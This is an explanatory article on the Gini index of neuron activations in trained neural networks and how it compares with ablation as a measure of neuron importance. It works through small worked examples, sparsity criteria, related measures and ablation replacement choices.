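# Gini importance of neurons in trained neural networks, compared with ablation

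## What does "Gini importance" of a neuron mean?

The Gini index measures inequality, such as how unevenly a population shares its wealth. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use it to measure how unevenly activity spreads inside a network. Computed for one neuron over many inputs, the index shows whether the neuron responds to most of them alike or strongly to a few, and people sometimes treat that number as the neuron's importance. Ablation tests importance more directly, by removing the neuron and recording how the network's output or error changes. The two measures can rank the same neurons quite differently. The terminology adds to the confusion because "importance" has several meanings in this literature and "Gini importance" already has an established meaning in a different branch of machine learning.

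A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons, also called units. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The next layer multiplies this activation by the neuron's outgoing weights, and the process continues through to the output. Training adjusts all the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody decides in advance what each neuron will do. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, the output of one filter. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*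 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, therefore writes the activation as a function of both the text and the position within it.

According to *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), ranking neurons can help researchers control a model's output, reduce its number of parameters and gain general scientific knowledge of the model. Checking every possible set of neurons is infeasible. A word representation in BERT, an early language model, has 768 neurons, which can be ordered in 768! ways, and even finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead use scores that they can compute for each neuron.

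The score used to choose which neurons to delete matters a good deal. In *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025) deleted a quarter of the neurons in the feedforward layers of Gemma-2B, a small language model. The intact model averaged 59.2 on seven benchmarks. The average fell to 38.8 when they deleted neurons at random, to 23.4 when they deleted those with the smallest outgoing weights, and to 45.0 when they deleted those whose outgoing weights were most evenly spread.

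### The activation table

Run the network on N inputs, write down the activation of each of the n neurons in a layer, and the result is a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The entry aᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron j on input i. In a language model a row usually stands for a token rather than a whole text. Here is an invented example with eight images and four neurons:

| Input | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
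|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | cat | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | cat | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | dog | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | dog | 2 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 16, so all four neurons have the same average activation of 2, but their profiles are very different. Neuron 1 has the same activation on every input, neuron 2 is active mostly on cats, neuron 3 is active on a single dog, and neuron 4 is always active but more so on cats. To rank neurons, we have to compute a score for each column. A score computed across a row compares the neurons on one input, so it describes the layer rather than any single neuron.

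### Behaviour, decodability and effect

Some scores can be computed from a neuron's column of activations alone. Examples are the average activation, the Gini index of the column, and the share of inputs on which the neuron is inactive, which is the basis of what *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) calls lifetime sparsity. These activation statistics describe how the neuron behaves. Some researchers present such statistics as measures of importance. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), a study of neurons that respond differently to original and AI-written prose, has a section on "neuron importance scoring" in which all five scores come from recorded activations. One is the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds 0.1. The final ranking, however, uses the standardised difference between a neuron's mean activations on the two kinds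 of text, which also requires knowing which texts are original and which are AI-written.

When the calculation uses labels, the quantity is closer to decodability, which is how well someone could predict a property of the input from the activations alone. In the example, the animal can always be identified from neuron 4 and neuron 1 is no help. Researchers usually measure decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. The size of the weight that the probe gives to a neuron can then serve as the neuron's score.

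None of this touches the network itself. To find a neuron's causal effect, one has to change its activation and run the rest of the computation again. Ablation replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and the ablation effect is the change in some chosen metric. One version appears among the baselines in *NEAT* (2025), which presents a method for finding neurons tied to concepts:

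effect of neuron j = log p(w\* | s) − log p₋ⱼ(w\* | s)

Here w\* is the word that the intact model ranks first for sentence s, and p₋ⱼ is the model's probability after ablation of neuron j. The field uses "neuron importance" loosely, also applying it to the size of the activation, the length of the vector of outgoing weights, and the product of the two. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) defends the product by arguing that activation magnitude alone shows how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it influences the next representation. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) instead used "conductance", the flow of attribution for a prediction through a hidden neuron, and checked it partly with ablation studies.

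The activation table is not enough to determine whether a neuron affects the network's output. If all of neuron 4's outgoing weights were set to zero, its column in the table would stay the same, but ablating it would have no effect.

That case is constructed, but in trained models too, the information that can be read from a neuron can differ from what the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the neurons in a multilingual BERT for grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The first used the weights of a linear probe, and the second used a probe that assumes Gaussian activations. The third, Probeless, used the differences between a neuron's average activations under different labels. For small sets of neurons, the Gaussian ranking picked out the most decodable information. They then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards the averages of a different label and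 counted how often the model kept the right word but changed its grammatical form. For Spanish gender in layer 2, the share of predictions that changed in this way levelled off at 37% with 50 neurons for Probeless, and at 25% with 80 neurons for the Gaussian ranking. They conclude that encoded information and used information overlap but are not the same.

Later work on other parts of networks also finds that information a probe can read may not affect the model's output. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe can read the count accurately from the final-layer object tokens, yet replacing their activations does not change the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flips predictions even though probes recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many of the features a truthfulness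 probe relies on have little causal effect on the model's answers. Interventions can also mislead. When the experiments in *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted the direction a probe had found, a newly trained probe could still recover the variable. The damage to the model therefore showed how much the deletion had disturbed one linear encoding of the variable, not whether the model needed the information.

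Barez and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence before they assign a meaning to a neuron. In their example, a neuron for "blue" should have a large activation at the word "blue" and an activation near zero elsewhere, and manipulating it should push the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

### Gini importance in random forests

In most of machine learning "Gini importance" has a fixed meaning, and it has to do with decision trees. A decision tree sorts items by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on a single variable. To choose a test, the tree-growing procedure measures how mixed the labels are before and after it. The measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws (with replacement) from a group have different labels:

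impurity = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group with label k. The eight images in the table are half cats and half dogs, so their impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Take the test "is neuron 2 above 3.5?". Three images pass, all of them cats, and their impurity is 0. The five that fail are one cat and four dogs, with impurity 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is (3/8 × 0) + (5/8 × 0.32) = 0.20, a decrease of 0.30. That is the best that neuron 2 can do. A cut on neuron 4 anywhere between 1 and 3 separates the animals completely and gives a decrease of 0.50. Neuron 3 allows only one cut, which sets a single dog apart and gives 0.07, and neuron 1 allows none.

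A random forest consists of many such trees. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the variables. Leo Breiman, who gave the method its standard form, proposed scoring a variable by adding up the impurity decreases at all the nodes that split on it, weighting each decrease by the share of the data that reaches the node, and averaging the totals over the trees. This score is called the mean decrease in Gini impurity, or Gini importance.

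Statisticians have long known that the score is biased toward variables with more possible cuts. The procedure tries every possible cut on every variable and keeps the best, so a variable with more cuts has more chances to score well by luck. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* explains this for the case in which no variable carries any information. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, advises against suggesting the measure to applied researchers. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a corrected version that adds almost no computing time. Other studies, such as *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026), check the result by permutation, in which they shuffle one variable's values in held-out data and measure how much accuracy the forest loses.

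The bias need not arise when every variable has the same number of distinct values. *A comparison of random forest and its Gini importance* makes this point about continuous spectral measurements. Neurons may not meet that condition. If the nonlinearity sets negative sums to zero, a tree can split at no more than k places on a neuron that is active on k of N inputs, with k smaller than N, but at up to N − 1 places on a neuron that is active on all of them. The bias would then work against rarely active neurons, the same ones that a measure of inequality ranks highest.

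Researchers can train a random forest on a table of neuron activations and rank the neurons by their Gini importance. The ranking would measure decodability, because the forest predicts a label from the activations without further use of the network. Permutation importance resembles ablation, but it shuffles the forest's input and doesn't change the network. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, similarly used forests on recordings from inside the brains of 100 people to find which signals predicted the category of the picture they were looking at. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) trains a forest on the gradients of language model neurons (how the output responds to small changes in a neuron) rather than their activations.

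The phrase is rarely used for hidden activations, but Huang, Liang and colleagues (2019) use it in the forest sense in *DIANet*. Their image classifier has a shared module that passes information between layers, and they fitted a forest to predict the module's state at one layer from its states at earlier layers. A forest that predicts numbers normally splits on variance, so "Gini" is a loose label even here. In the first of the network's three stages, the fifth layer contributed more to the prediction for the seventeenth than the fifteenth or sixteenth did. They also removed the module from one stage at a time. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.4% when they removed it from the third stage, where the forest had shown the heaviest exchange between layers, and to about 76.3% when they removed it from either of the others. The agreement between the forest and the ablation is suggestive, but it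 rests on only three stages, and removing the module from the third also removed the most parameters.

### The Gini index of activations

The measure to compare with ablation is the other Gini, the index of inequality, which needs no labels. It ranges from 0, when all the numbers in a list are equal, to 1 − 1/N, when all but one of the N numbers are 0. In the example, the columns have indices of 0.88 for neuron 3, 0.55 for neuron 2, 0.25 for neuron 4 and 0 for neuron 1. Ranking the neurons by their best single split gives the order 4, 2, 3, 1, so someone who mistook the inequality index for the split-based Gini would put neuron 3 first instead of neuron 4.

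Gini impurity and the Gini coefficient have similar enough formulas to be confused. Stahlberg and Kumar apply Gini impurity to a neuron's outgoing weights, after rescaling their absolute values to sum to 1. Used this way, impurity also measures how evenly the weights are spread, but in the opposite direction from the coefficient. It is 1 − 1/n for n equal weights and 0 when only one weight is non-zero.

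"Gini importance" is not a standard name for a neuron's Gini index. Research on neural networks usually uses the index to measure sparsity, the degree to which a few entries of a list hold most of its total. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) recommends it because it depends on each entry's share of the total and allows comparisons between lists of different lengths. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) computes it across the last hidden state of a language model, and *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) computes it across all the activations of a reinforcement-learning agent, stacked into one list. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) applies it to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Each of these calculations gives one number for a whole representation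 or map, so it cannot rank individual neurons.

Ranking neurons requires the Gini index of each column, the per-neuron Gini. The grokking study that defines lifetime sparsity computes a similar measure, Hoyer sparsity, for each neuron across all samples, but uses it to describe the trained network rather than to test what each neuron contributes. No published study appears to have compared the per-neuron Gini directly with ablation. Most of the relevant experiments use a related measure, class selectivity, which measures how much more a neuron responds to its preferred class than to the others.

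## How is the Gini index of activations computed, and what does it measure?

The Gini index comes from economics, where it summarises the Lorenz curve, a graph of how a population shares its wealth. For a neuron, the curve shows the running total of its activations, added from smallest to largest, as a share of their sum. Neuron 2's activations in the table above, sorted, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 5, which sum to 16. The four inputs with the lowest activations contribute nothing, the lowest five contribute 3/16 of the total (19%), the lowest six 7/16 (44%), the lowest seven 11/16 (69%), and all eight 100%.

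For a neuron with the same activation on every input, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more a neuron's total activation depends on a few inputs, the further the curve falls below that line. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Doubling the area makes the index approach 1, rather than 0.5, when almost all the inputs contribute nothing. For neuron 2, the area under the curve is 0.227, so the index is 2 × (0.5 − 0.227) ≈ 0.55.

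A general formula follows from cutting the area under the curve into N vertical strips, one per input. Write c₍ₖ₎ for the kth smallest activation and S for the total. The kth activation raises the curve by c₍ₖ₎/S, and this adds half a strip's worth of area at position k and a full strip's worth at each of the N − k positions to its right. One minus twice the total area is the form that appears in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*:

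G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / S) × (N − k + ½) / N

Because the shares c₍ₖ₎/S add up to 1, the leading 1 can go inside the sum, which gives a shorter version:

G = Σₖ (2k − N − 1) c₍ₖ₎ / (N S)

With eight inputs, the weights 2k − N − 1 are −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Neuron 2 is active only in the top four positions, so its index is (1 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 4 + 7 × 5) / (8 × 16) = 70/128 = 0.55, as before.

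The index also equals the average gap between two activations drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the mean. Neuron 4 has an activation of 3 on cats and 1 on dogs. Two random draws differ by 2 half the time and by 0 the other half, so the average gap is 1. Twice the mean is 4, so the index is 1/4, or 0.25.

### Reading the values

When a single input accounts for all of a neuron's activation, only the last term of the sum is nonzero, and the Gini index reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N. This maximum is 0.875 for eight inputs and 0.9999 for ten thousand. The index is undefined for a neuron that is never active, because its total activation is zero.

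If a neuron has the same positive activation on a fraction p of the inputs and zero activation on the rest, its Gini index is 1 − p, the share of inputs on which it is inactive. Its Lorenz curve stays at zero across the inactive inputs, then rises in a straight line to the top corner. The area under the curve is a triangle of size p/2, so G = 1 − 2(p/2) = 1 − p, regardless of how large the activation is.

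Real neurons vary in height when they are active, which adds a second term. If G₊ is the Gini index computed over the active inputs alone, then

G = (1 − p) + p G₊

Neuron 2 is active on half the inputs, and its four active values (3, 4, 4, 5) have an index of 0.09. Its overall index is therefore 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.55, nearly all of it from the inputs on which the neuron is silent. The index cannot be lower than the share of silent inputs, so for a neuron that is mostly silent it measures little beyond how often the neuron is active.

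A neuron with no particular specialisation is a useful benchmark. Suppose its incoming sums follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets the negative ones to zero. The neuron is active half the time, and its active values have an index of √2 − 1, or 0.41. The formula then gives an index of 0.71 for all its activations, however wide the bell curve is. A neuron that receives only random noise should therefore have an index of about 0.7, which may look high on a scale from 0 to 1.

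### One neuron or one layer

The formula works on any list of non-negative numbers, so one can apply it to either a row or a column of the activation table. *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* (Chauhan, Masquelier and Cottereau, 2021) defines both versions for simulated neurons of the visual cortex. Its "temporal" sparsity is the index of one neuron across inputs, which is the per-neuron Gini that a ranking requires. Its "spatial" sparsity is the index across all the neurons for one input, which is the layer Gini. Other neuroscientists usually call these lifetime sparseness and population sparseness.

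The per-neuron Gini and the layer Gini can differ greatly. If all thousand neurons in a layer are active on the same one input in a thousand, with equal activations, each neuron has a per-neuron Gini of 0.999, but the layer Gini on that input is 0. If instead ten of the thousand neurons are always active at the same value and the others are always off, the layer Gini is 0.99 on every input, but each of the ten active neurons has a per-neuron Gini of 0.

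In the example table, the layer Gini is 0.40 for the first cat and 0.64 for the dog that activates neuron 3. Averaging the activations over all inputs first gives a layer Gini of 0, because every neuron has a mean activation of 2. The per-neuron Gini values still range from 0 to 0.88.

Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, found the same contrast in a simulated network of randomly connected spiking neurons. They used their own indices, which also run from 0 to 1. Population sparseness among the excitatory neurons was about 0.72 for every stimulus, because the stimuli were all statistically alike. Selectivity varied widely between individual excitatory neurons, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.16. A single figure for the layer would not show that variation.

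Ebitz, Tu and Hayden (2020) applied the layer version to real brains in *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits*. They recorded neurons in three brain regions while two macaques chose between coloured shapes, and computed the Gini index across neurons for each trial, combining neurons that they had mostly recorded separately. When the animals were following a rule, firing rates fell in all three regions. The index also fell in the orbitofrontal cortex, from 0.562 to 0.541, and in the dorsal striatum. It rose slightly in the ventral striatum, from 0.658 to 0.662, so activity can become more concentrated while its total amount falls.

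Both of these Gini studies misstate the scale. Ebitz and colleagues write that the index equals 0.5 when every neuron contributes equally, but their own formula gives 0. The error probably comes from the area under the diagonal, which is 0.5. Chauhan and colleagues write that the index equals 1 when only one unit responds. For their networks of 225 units the maximum is 0.996, so the error is negligible, but it can be large for a short list. Multiplying the index by N/(N − 1) makes the maximum exactly 1 and leaves the ranking of neurons unchanged if they all have the same N inputs.

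A neuron's Gini index also depends on what the researcher counts as an input. Suppose a language-model neuron has the same positive activation on every full stop and zero activation on all other tokens, and one token in twenty is a full stop. Its index across tokens is 0.95. If the researcher first averages the activation over each text, the index drops close to 0, because most texts contain full stops at a similar rate. The same choice arises in convolutional networks, where a channel has a separate value at every position in an image.

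### The six criteria

The usual argument for preferring the Gini index to other measures of concentration comes from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, in which Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria. The first four criteria come from Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, except that Dalton thought multiplying every income by the same factor should reduce inequality, and later economists decided it should make no difference. The other two come from an earlier paper that Rickard co-wrote on the Gini index of speech.

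The criteria all assume that a measure ignores the order of the list and uses only magnitudes. Because the Gini index ignores order, it differs from class selectivity. If we shuffle neuron 2's activations among the eight images so that it is active on two cats and two dogs, its index is still 0.55, although the neuron is much less useful for telling the animals apart.

The table below restates each criterion in terms of activations and applies it to neuron 2, whose index starts at 0.55. The last column gives examples of measures that Hurley and Rickard list as failing that criterion.

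| Criterion | Requirement | Change to neuron 2 | New index | Some measures that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving activation from a higher input to a lower one reduces sparsity | Move 0.5 from the 5 to the 3 | 0.52 | Number of zeros, kurtosis |
| Scaling | Multiplying every activation by a constant changes nothing | Double every activation | 0.55 | Sum of activations, number below a threshold |
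| Rising Tide | Adding a constant to every activation reduces sparsity | Add 2 to every activation | 0.27 | Number of zeros |
| Cloning | Repeating the whole dataset changes nothing | Run every image twice | 0.55 | Hoyer, kurtosis |
| Bill Gates | Sparsity keeps rising as one activation grows very large | Raise the 5 to 50 | 0.79 | Number of zeros, sum of activations |
| Babies | Adding silent inputs increases sparsity | Add eight silent images | 0.77 | Kurtosis, sum of activations |

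The Robin Hood criterion comes closest to defining what all these measures are supposed to capture. The number of zeros fails it because that count doesn't change when a small amount is transferred between two active inputs. Kurtosis, here the sum of fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares, can even rise when it should fall. In the list 0.3, 1, 2, moving 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3 makes the numbers more equal but raises the kurtosis.

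The Gini index doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so a neuron whose activations never exceed 0.01 can have the same index as one whose activations reach 100. This matters a lot if the index is treated as a measure of importance. In Pehlevan and Sompolinsky's simulations, more selective neurons tended to respond more weakly. The correlation between a neuron's selectivity and its strongest response was −0.69 for excitatory neurons and −0.73 for inhibitory neurons. They attribute this to the firing threshold, which a weakly driven neuron crosses for only a few stimuli. In such a network, ranking by selectivity would put many of the weakest neurons near the top.

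Under Rising Tide, adding a constant b to every activation multiplies the index by mean/(mean + b), where mean is the average activation before the addition. The numerator of the short formula doesn't change, because the weights add up to zero, but the total increases. For example, neuron 4's activations are 3 on cats and 1 on dogs, which is the same as 2 and 0 with a constant 1 added. Adding the constant lowers its index from 0.50 to 0.25, although the neuron separates cats from dogs equally well either way.

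Cloning means that the index depends on the distribution of activations, not on how many inputs the researcher ran. Hurley and Rickard checked this by drawing larger and larger samples from a fixed distribution, and only the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis settled to a stable value. However, the sample must still be large enough to include inputs that activate the neuron. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, analysed recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a memory region, made while patients looked at about 100 different people, places and objects. They estimated that 93% of the cells in the hippocampus respond to only about 0.1% of such stimuli. Roughly nine in ten of those cells would stay below the response threshold throughout a session of that length, so the recordings would miss the responses that make them selective.

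The Bill Gates property means that one extreme activation can push the index towards its maximum, whatever the neuron does on all the other inputs. The Babies property makes the index depend on what else is in the dataset. If we add 992 pictures of cars to the eight animals, and neuron 2 outputs zero on all of them, its index rises from 0.55 to 0.996 even though the neuron has not changed. A per-neuron Gini therefore always describes a neuron together with a set of inputs.

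Two of the six criteria follow from the others. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling must also satisfy Bill Gates. Moving the same small proportion of every other activation to the largest one is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises sparsity. Scaling the list up until the smaller activations return to their original values then leaves sparsity unchanged. The result is the original list with a larger maximum and higher sparsity. A similar argument that starts from several copies of the list shows that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies.

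Some of the published results need correcting. The paper lists the ratio of the root of the summed squares to the plain sum as failing Rising Tide and the Hoyer measure as passing it. For a list of fixed length, the Hoyer measure is a rescaled version of that ratio, so the two must pass or fail together, and both pass. The paper's summary of test cases also prints the Rising Tide inequality backwards. Adding 0.5 to each number in the list 1, 3, 5 lowers the Gini index from 0.30 to 0.25, as the criterion requires. The test case for Cloning compares 0, 1, 3, 5 with 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, which is not a clone because the 3 and the 5 appear only once. The Gini index is 0.47 for the first list and 0.57 for the second, so it would fail the test as printed, though it passes on a true clone.

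### Treves–Rolls, Hoyer and entropy

Hurley and Rickard conclude that only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria. This is true of their fifteen measures, but those did not include the one that Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls made popular in neuroscience:

a = (mean of c)² / (mean of c²)

For an on-off neuron, a equals p, the fraction of inputs on which it is active, so 1 − a rises with sparsity. 1 − a also satisfies all six criteria. Four of them hold because it depends only on the standard deviation divided by the mean. Robin Hood transfers reduce the standard deviation without changing the mean, scaling multiplies both by the same factor, adding a constant raises only the mean, and repeating the dataset changes neither. The other two follow from the proofs above.

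The Hoyer measure divides the sum of the activations by the root of their summed squares and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

Hoyer = (√N − Σc / √(Σc²)) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure equals √N (1 − √a) / (√N − 1), where a is the Treves–Rolls sparseness, so for any fixed number of inputs the two measures rank neurons in the same order of sparseness. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning, and Hurley and Rickard accept that it is as good as the Gini index when all the lists have the same length, as they do for neurons in one network run on one dataset.

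To compute entropy, we treat each activation's share of the total, s = c/S, as a probability and take H = −Σ s ln s, which is largest when all the shares are equal. The quantity 1 − H/ln N is then a sparsity score between 0 and 1. (Researchers also apply entropy to how often a language-model neuron is active in each of several languages.) Hurley and Rickard mark both of their Shannon entropy measures as failing all six criteria, but this result depends largely on how they defined the measures. The first uses squared activations and generally rises as activity spreads out, whereas the other measures generally fall. Contrary to their table, it satisfies Scaling. If we use plain shares instead of squared activations, ln N − H satisfies all six criteria.

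The next table lists four scores for each neuron in the example and for an additional neuron 5, which has an activation of 1 on seven images and 9 on the eighth. All five neurons have a mean activation of 2.

| Neuron | Sorted activations | Gini | Treves–Rolls (1 − a) | Hoyer | Entropy (1 − H/ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
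| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 16 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

All four scores rank neuron 3 first, neuron 4 fourth and neuron 1 last, but they differ on the order of neurons 2 and 5. The Gini index and entropy rank neuron 2 higher because it does not activate on half the images. Treves–Rolls and Hoyer rank neuron 5 higher because they square the activations, which gives extra weight to its one large activation.

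The Lorenz curves show when such disagreements can occur. If one neuron's curve lies below another's everywhere, every measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning ranks the first neuron as sparser. If the curves cross, the criteria don't determine which neuron is sparser. The curves of neurons 2 and 5 cross because the lowest four images account for none of neuron 2's total and a quarter of neuron 5's, but the lowest seven account for 69% of neuron 2's total and only 44% of neuron 5's. Choosing the Gini index over Treves–Rolls therefore gives more weight to widespread silence than to a single high peak, and none of the six criteria supports that choice.

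Magyar and Collins criticise the Treves–Rolls measure for missing this kind of peak. Earlier work had reported an average *a* of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus, which suggests that each cell responds to about a third of what the animal sees. Counting only responses above a threshold, Magyar and Collins estimated that a small group of human hippocampal cells each respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the large majority to 0.1%. Species differences may explain part of the gap. But Magyar and Collins argue that when a neuron fires a little for many stimuli and very strongly for a few, *a* can mostly reflect variation among the low responses and hardly be affected by the strong ones.

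The same objection applies even more strongly to the Gini index. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 999 inputs and 20 on the last. Its Treves–Rolls score 1 − a is 0.26, but its Gini index is only 0.02, so it would rank near the bottom by Gini index despite a response twenty times its usual level. Counting the inputs above a threshold would detect the peak, but the result would depend entirely on where the threshold is set, which Hurley and Rickard consider undesirable. Magyar and Collins also accept that a threshold suits neurons that are usually quiet and makes much less sense for those that fire constantly at varying rates.

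### Negative activations

The formula applies directly to ReLU activations because they are never negative. Many language models use other nonlinearities, whose activations can be negative. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has outputs as low as about −0.17. In a SwiGLU layer, each activation is the product of two separately computed numbers and can be a large positive or negative number.

The formula gives meaningless results when some activations are negative. For the activations −3, 1, 1 and 2, the total is 1 and the index is 3.75. If the total were negative, the index would be negative too, and if the total were zero, the index would be undefined. Subtracting the smallest value from every activation makes them all non-negative, but by the Rising Tide formula, the result then depends heavily on a single extreme input. Setting negative values to zero ignores their effect on the next layer,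 which is roughly right for GELU but can be badly wrong for SwiGLU.

The most common solution is to take absolute values, in line with Hurley and Rickard's assumption that only magnitudes count. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, did this for attributions, which are signed estimates of how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They tested whether training a network on deliberately perturbed inputs makes its attributions sparser. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this training raised the average Gini index by 0.06, compared with 0.004 for a standard penalty on large weights. They reported changes rather than levels because most MNIST pixels are black, so even an ordinary network's attributions can already have a high index. In defining the index, they wrongly give its value as 1 for a list with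 a single non-zero entry and leave out the factor of 2 when describing it as an area, but the formula printed beside the definition is correct.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of an activation, which determines the direction of the neuron's effect on the next layer. This may not be a problem for attributions, where size may be all that matters. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −2 on every cat and +2 on every dog, its absolute values are all 2. Its index is therefore 0, the same as that of neuron 1, which has the same activation on every image. Yet this neuron distinguishes cats from dogs perfectly, and its contribution to the next layer has opposite signs for the two animals.

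Taking absolute values also lowers the index of a GELU neuron, especially when its peak is low. A ReLU neuron with an activation of 1 on one input out of eight and 0 on the rest has an index of 0.88. A GELU neuron with the same peak but an activation of −0.17 on the other seven inputs has an index of 0.33. If its peak were 16, the index would be 0.81. Two networks with different nonlinearities may have different Gini values just because of these small negative activations.

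A more informative option is to compute the index twice, once with the negative activations set to zero and once with the positive activations set to zero and the signs of the rest reversed. The neuron that separates cats from dogs then has an index of 0.50 in each direction, and neuron 1 has an index of 0 for its positive part and none for its negative part. But this gives each neuron two scores, so ranking the neurons requires a rule for combining them.

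## How does ablation measure a neuron's importance?

An ablation experiment runs the network twice on each input. The first run is an ordinary one and gives the value of a chosen metric, such as the loss, the error that training reduces. In the second run, the researcher overwrites the neuron's activation with a replacement value, and every later layer computes its own activations from the altered one. The researcher records the metric again, takes the difference and averages it over the inputs:

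effect of neuron j = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(xᵢ; aⱼ := v) − L(xᵢ)]

Here L(xᵢ) is the loss on input i and v is the replacement value. A positive effect means the network does worse without the neuron. The weights stay fixed, so the result describes the network as trained. A retrained network might learn to do without the neuron. In a language model, the researcher must also choose whether to overwrite the activation at every token or only at some. In a convolutional network, ablating a channel means overwriting it at every position in the image. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this by setting the channel's bias (the constant added to its sum) to minus infinity, so that its output was always zero.

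Suppose the network behind the table of cats and dogs adds the activations of neurons 1 and 4 and answers "cat" if the sum is above 3.5. The sum is 5 for every cat and 3 for every dog, so all eight answers are right. With neuron 4 set to 0, the sum is 2 for every image, so the network always answers "dog" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Ablating neuron 2 or 3 has no effect, because this network doesn't use them.

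### Replacement values

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another, randomly drawn input. The choice of method affects the result even in the small example. Setting neuron 1 to 0 lowers every sum by 2 and makes the network classify every cat as a dog. Replacing its activation with the mean, or with its activation on another image, changes nothing, because neuron 1 always has an activation of 2. A constant activation carries no information about the input, but the next layer's output may still depend on it.

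We can compare the three exactly if the activation reaches the output through a single weight w, with no nonlinearity in between. The table gives the average squared change in the output for a neuron whose activations have mean μ and variance σ². The last two columns use w = 1, as in the example.

| Replacement | Average squared change | Neuron 1 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | w²(μ² + σ²) | 4 | 5 |
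| Mean | w²σ² | 0 | 1 |
| Activation on another input | 2w²σ² | 0 | 2 |

Resampling gives twice the figure that mean ablation does because it removes the neuron's own variation and adds the same amount of unrelated variation.

When later layers are nonlinear, the replacement can disrupt the network more by putting it into a state that no real input produces. Setting neuron 1 to zero gives it a value it never takes, and so does setting neuron 3 to its mean of 2, because neuron 3 is always either 0 or 16. Resampling always gives a neuron one of its real activations, but the combination with other neurons' activations may be unfamiliar. For example, it could set neuron 2 to its highest activation, 5, on a dog for which neuron 4 is at 1, a pair that occurs in none of the eight images. For a ReLU neuron that is usually silent, zero is the least disruptive replacement on most inputs, because the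 neuron is already at zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes the activation's information about the input. Spoofing adds false information through the replacement value, which can make later layers respond as if the input were different, or in ways that training never shaped. To keep spoofing low, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

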